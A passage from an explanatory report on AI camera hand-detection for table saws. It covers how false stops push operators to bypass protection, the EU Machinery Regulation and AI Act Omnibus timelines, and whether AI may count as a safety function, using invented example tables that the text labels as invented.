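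The Preventive Contact System (PCS) on Felder saws uses the blade as a sensor. It measures changes in the electrical field, so glove colour should not matter, though BG BAU does not mention gloves. Its danger zone extends only a few millimetres around the blade. A hand at 2 m/s crosses 5 mm in 2.5 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for the blade to drop. Conductive materials such as metal can trigger the system by mistake, whereas BG BAU says the camera can be used with light metals and damp wood. The two methods might complement each other well, but none of the seven saws on BG BAU's list has both.

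### Why false stops lead people to switch protection off

Operators can turn PCS off with a key switch when they cut conductive material, and a red light flashes while it is off. The Hand Guard has no off switch. Under the 2026 test principle, users should not normally be able to deactivate a system that intervenes, unless deactivation avoids certain impairments it causes. The machine must then continuously indicate that the function is off. Designers should also avoid giving operators a reason to tamper with the system. False warnings can make operators lose trust in it, according to the test principle.

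An operator with a deadline and a saw that keeps stopping has a reason to bypass the camera. If he can't switch it off, he may use an older saw without one. In the following invented example, a more sensitive setting detects more hands but causes so many false stops that people bypass the camera more often.

| Setting | Hands found when the system is in use | Share of work done with it in use | Hands found overall |
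|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 99% | 85% | 84% |
| Less sensitive | 96% | 99% | 95% |

The less sensitive setting protects more hands because people leave it on. Even so, the plant should record each false stop with its image and find the cause, rather than raise the confidence threshold until the complaints stop. If most false stops come from one reflective fitting, covering it or retraining the detector is better than changing the threshold for every hand.

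### The EU rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. The original text gave the Regulation's starting date as 14 January 2027, but IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists a correction to 20 January 2027. The Machinery Directive applies until then.

A second law, the AI Act, places special duties on high-risk AI systems. According to *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* (Beckers, 2025), AI in a machine is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the machine needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties and changed how they apply to machinery.

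| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in certain other products; latest date for AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to machines directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out, manufacturers who follow the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act will meanwhile be presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI.

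Industry and trade unions disagree about the change. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomes the end of double conformity assessment and claims that a typical small or medium-sized firm will save up to €600,000 in the first year. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that standards cannot replace legal duties that do not yet exist.

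The new requirements are still unwritten, as the trade unions say. But the Omnibus did not remove any duties already in force, because the last of the AI Act's rules were not due to apply until August 2027 under the original timetable. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe, adds that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full. Because of the delay, the Regulation will apply for up to about 18 months without specific requirements for high-risk AI.

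Calling a camera an "assistance system" may not exempt it from these rules. GS-BAU-70 says that assistance systems are not safety components under the old Machinery Directive, but the amended AI Act counts a component as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce health risks, or if its failure would endanger people. The Act excludes user assistance only for aspects unrelated to safety. A camera that drops a blade to save fingers seems to fit the first part of this definition, even if the blade guard provides the required protection. A manufacturer should settle this with the machine's certification body.

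### Whether AI may serve as a safety function

DGUV Test's 2021 principles state that AI-based assistance systems cannot count as safety functions, and recommend conventional technology wherever it can do the job. Beckers advises caution mainly because tiny changes in conditions can greatly alter a model's output and because nobody can test every situation in which the model will have to work. The principles describe the preference for conventional technology as a reflection of the current state of the art, and Beckers expects better standards and methods to make a safety proof more likely.

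Beckers also argues for using AI now, as an additional layer of protection. Even a blade guard that meets every standard can't protect an operator who has pushed it out of the way, but the camera may still save his hand. Waiting for perfect proof would leave people relying on a guard that IFA says is often badly adjusted.

The benefit of the camera depends on whether people trust it enough to neglect the guard. In this invented example, a hand would reach the blade 100 times without any protection.

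| Situation | Contacts that the guard prevents | Share of the rest that the camera prevents | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 80 | – | 20 |
| Guard and camera, listed gloves | 80 | 90% | 2 |
| Neglected guard and camera, listed gloves | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| Neglected guard and camera, poorly recognised gloves | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Neglected guard and camera, unrecognised gloves | 50 | 0% | 50 |

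With familiar gloves, the camera prevents injuries even if operators become careless about the guard. This benefit disappears with gloves it detects poorly, and with gloves it fails to detect at all, operators are worse off than they were without the camera. Unlike a guard that is out of place, this failure isn't visible to them. DGUV Test's 2021 principles therefore require manufacturers to state the system's limits clearly and not to suggest protection that it doesn't provide.

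The published evaluations of the Hand Guard do not compare injuries on saws with and without it, so nobody yet knows which row of the table is closest to practice. But for now, both the case for an extra layer and the insurers' caution support installing the camera and keeping the guard. A plant can check whether it relies too much on the camera by repeating its risk assessment as if the camera were switched off. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the camera is an extra layer. Otherwise, the plant is using it as a protective device and needs another safeguard before anyone uses the saw.

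The same check works for inspection. If only a camera keeps cracked brake parts from reaching customers, the plant should add a second test, such as a pressure or ultrasonic test, that doesn't depend on how the part looks under the lamp.
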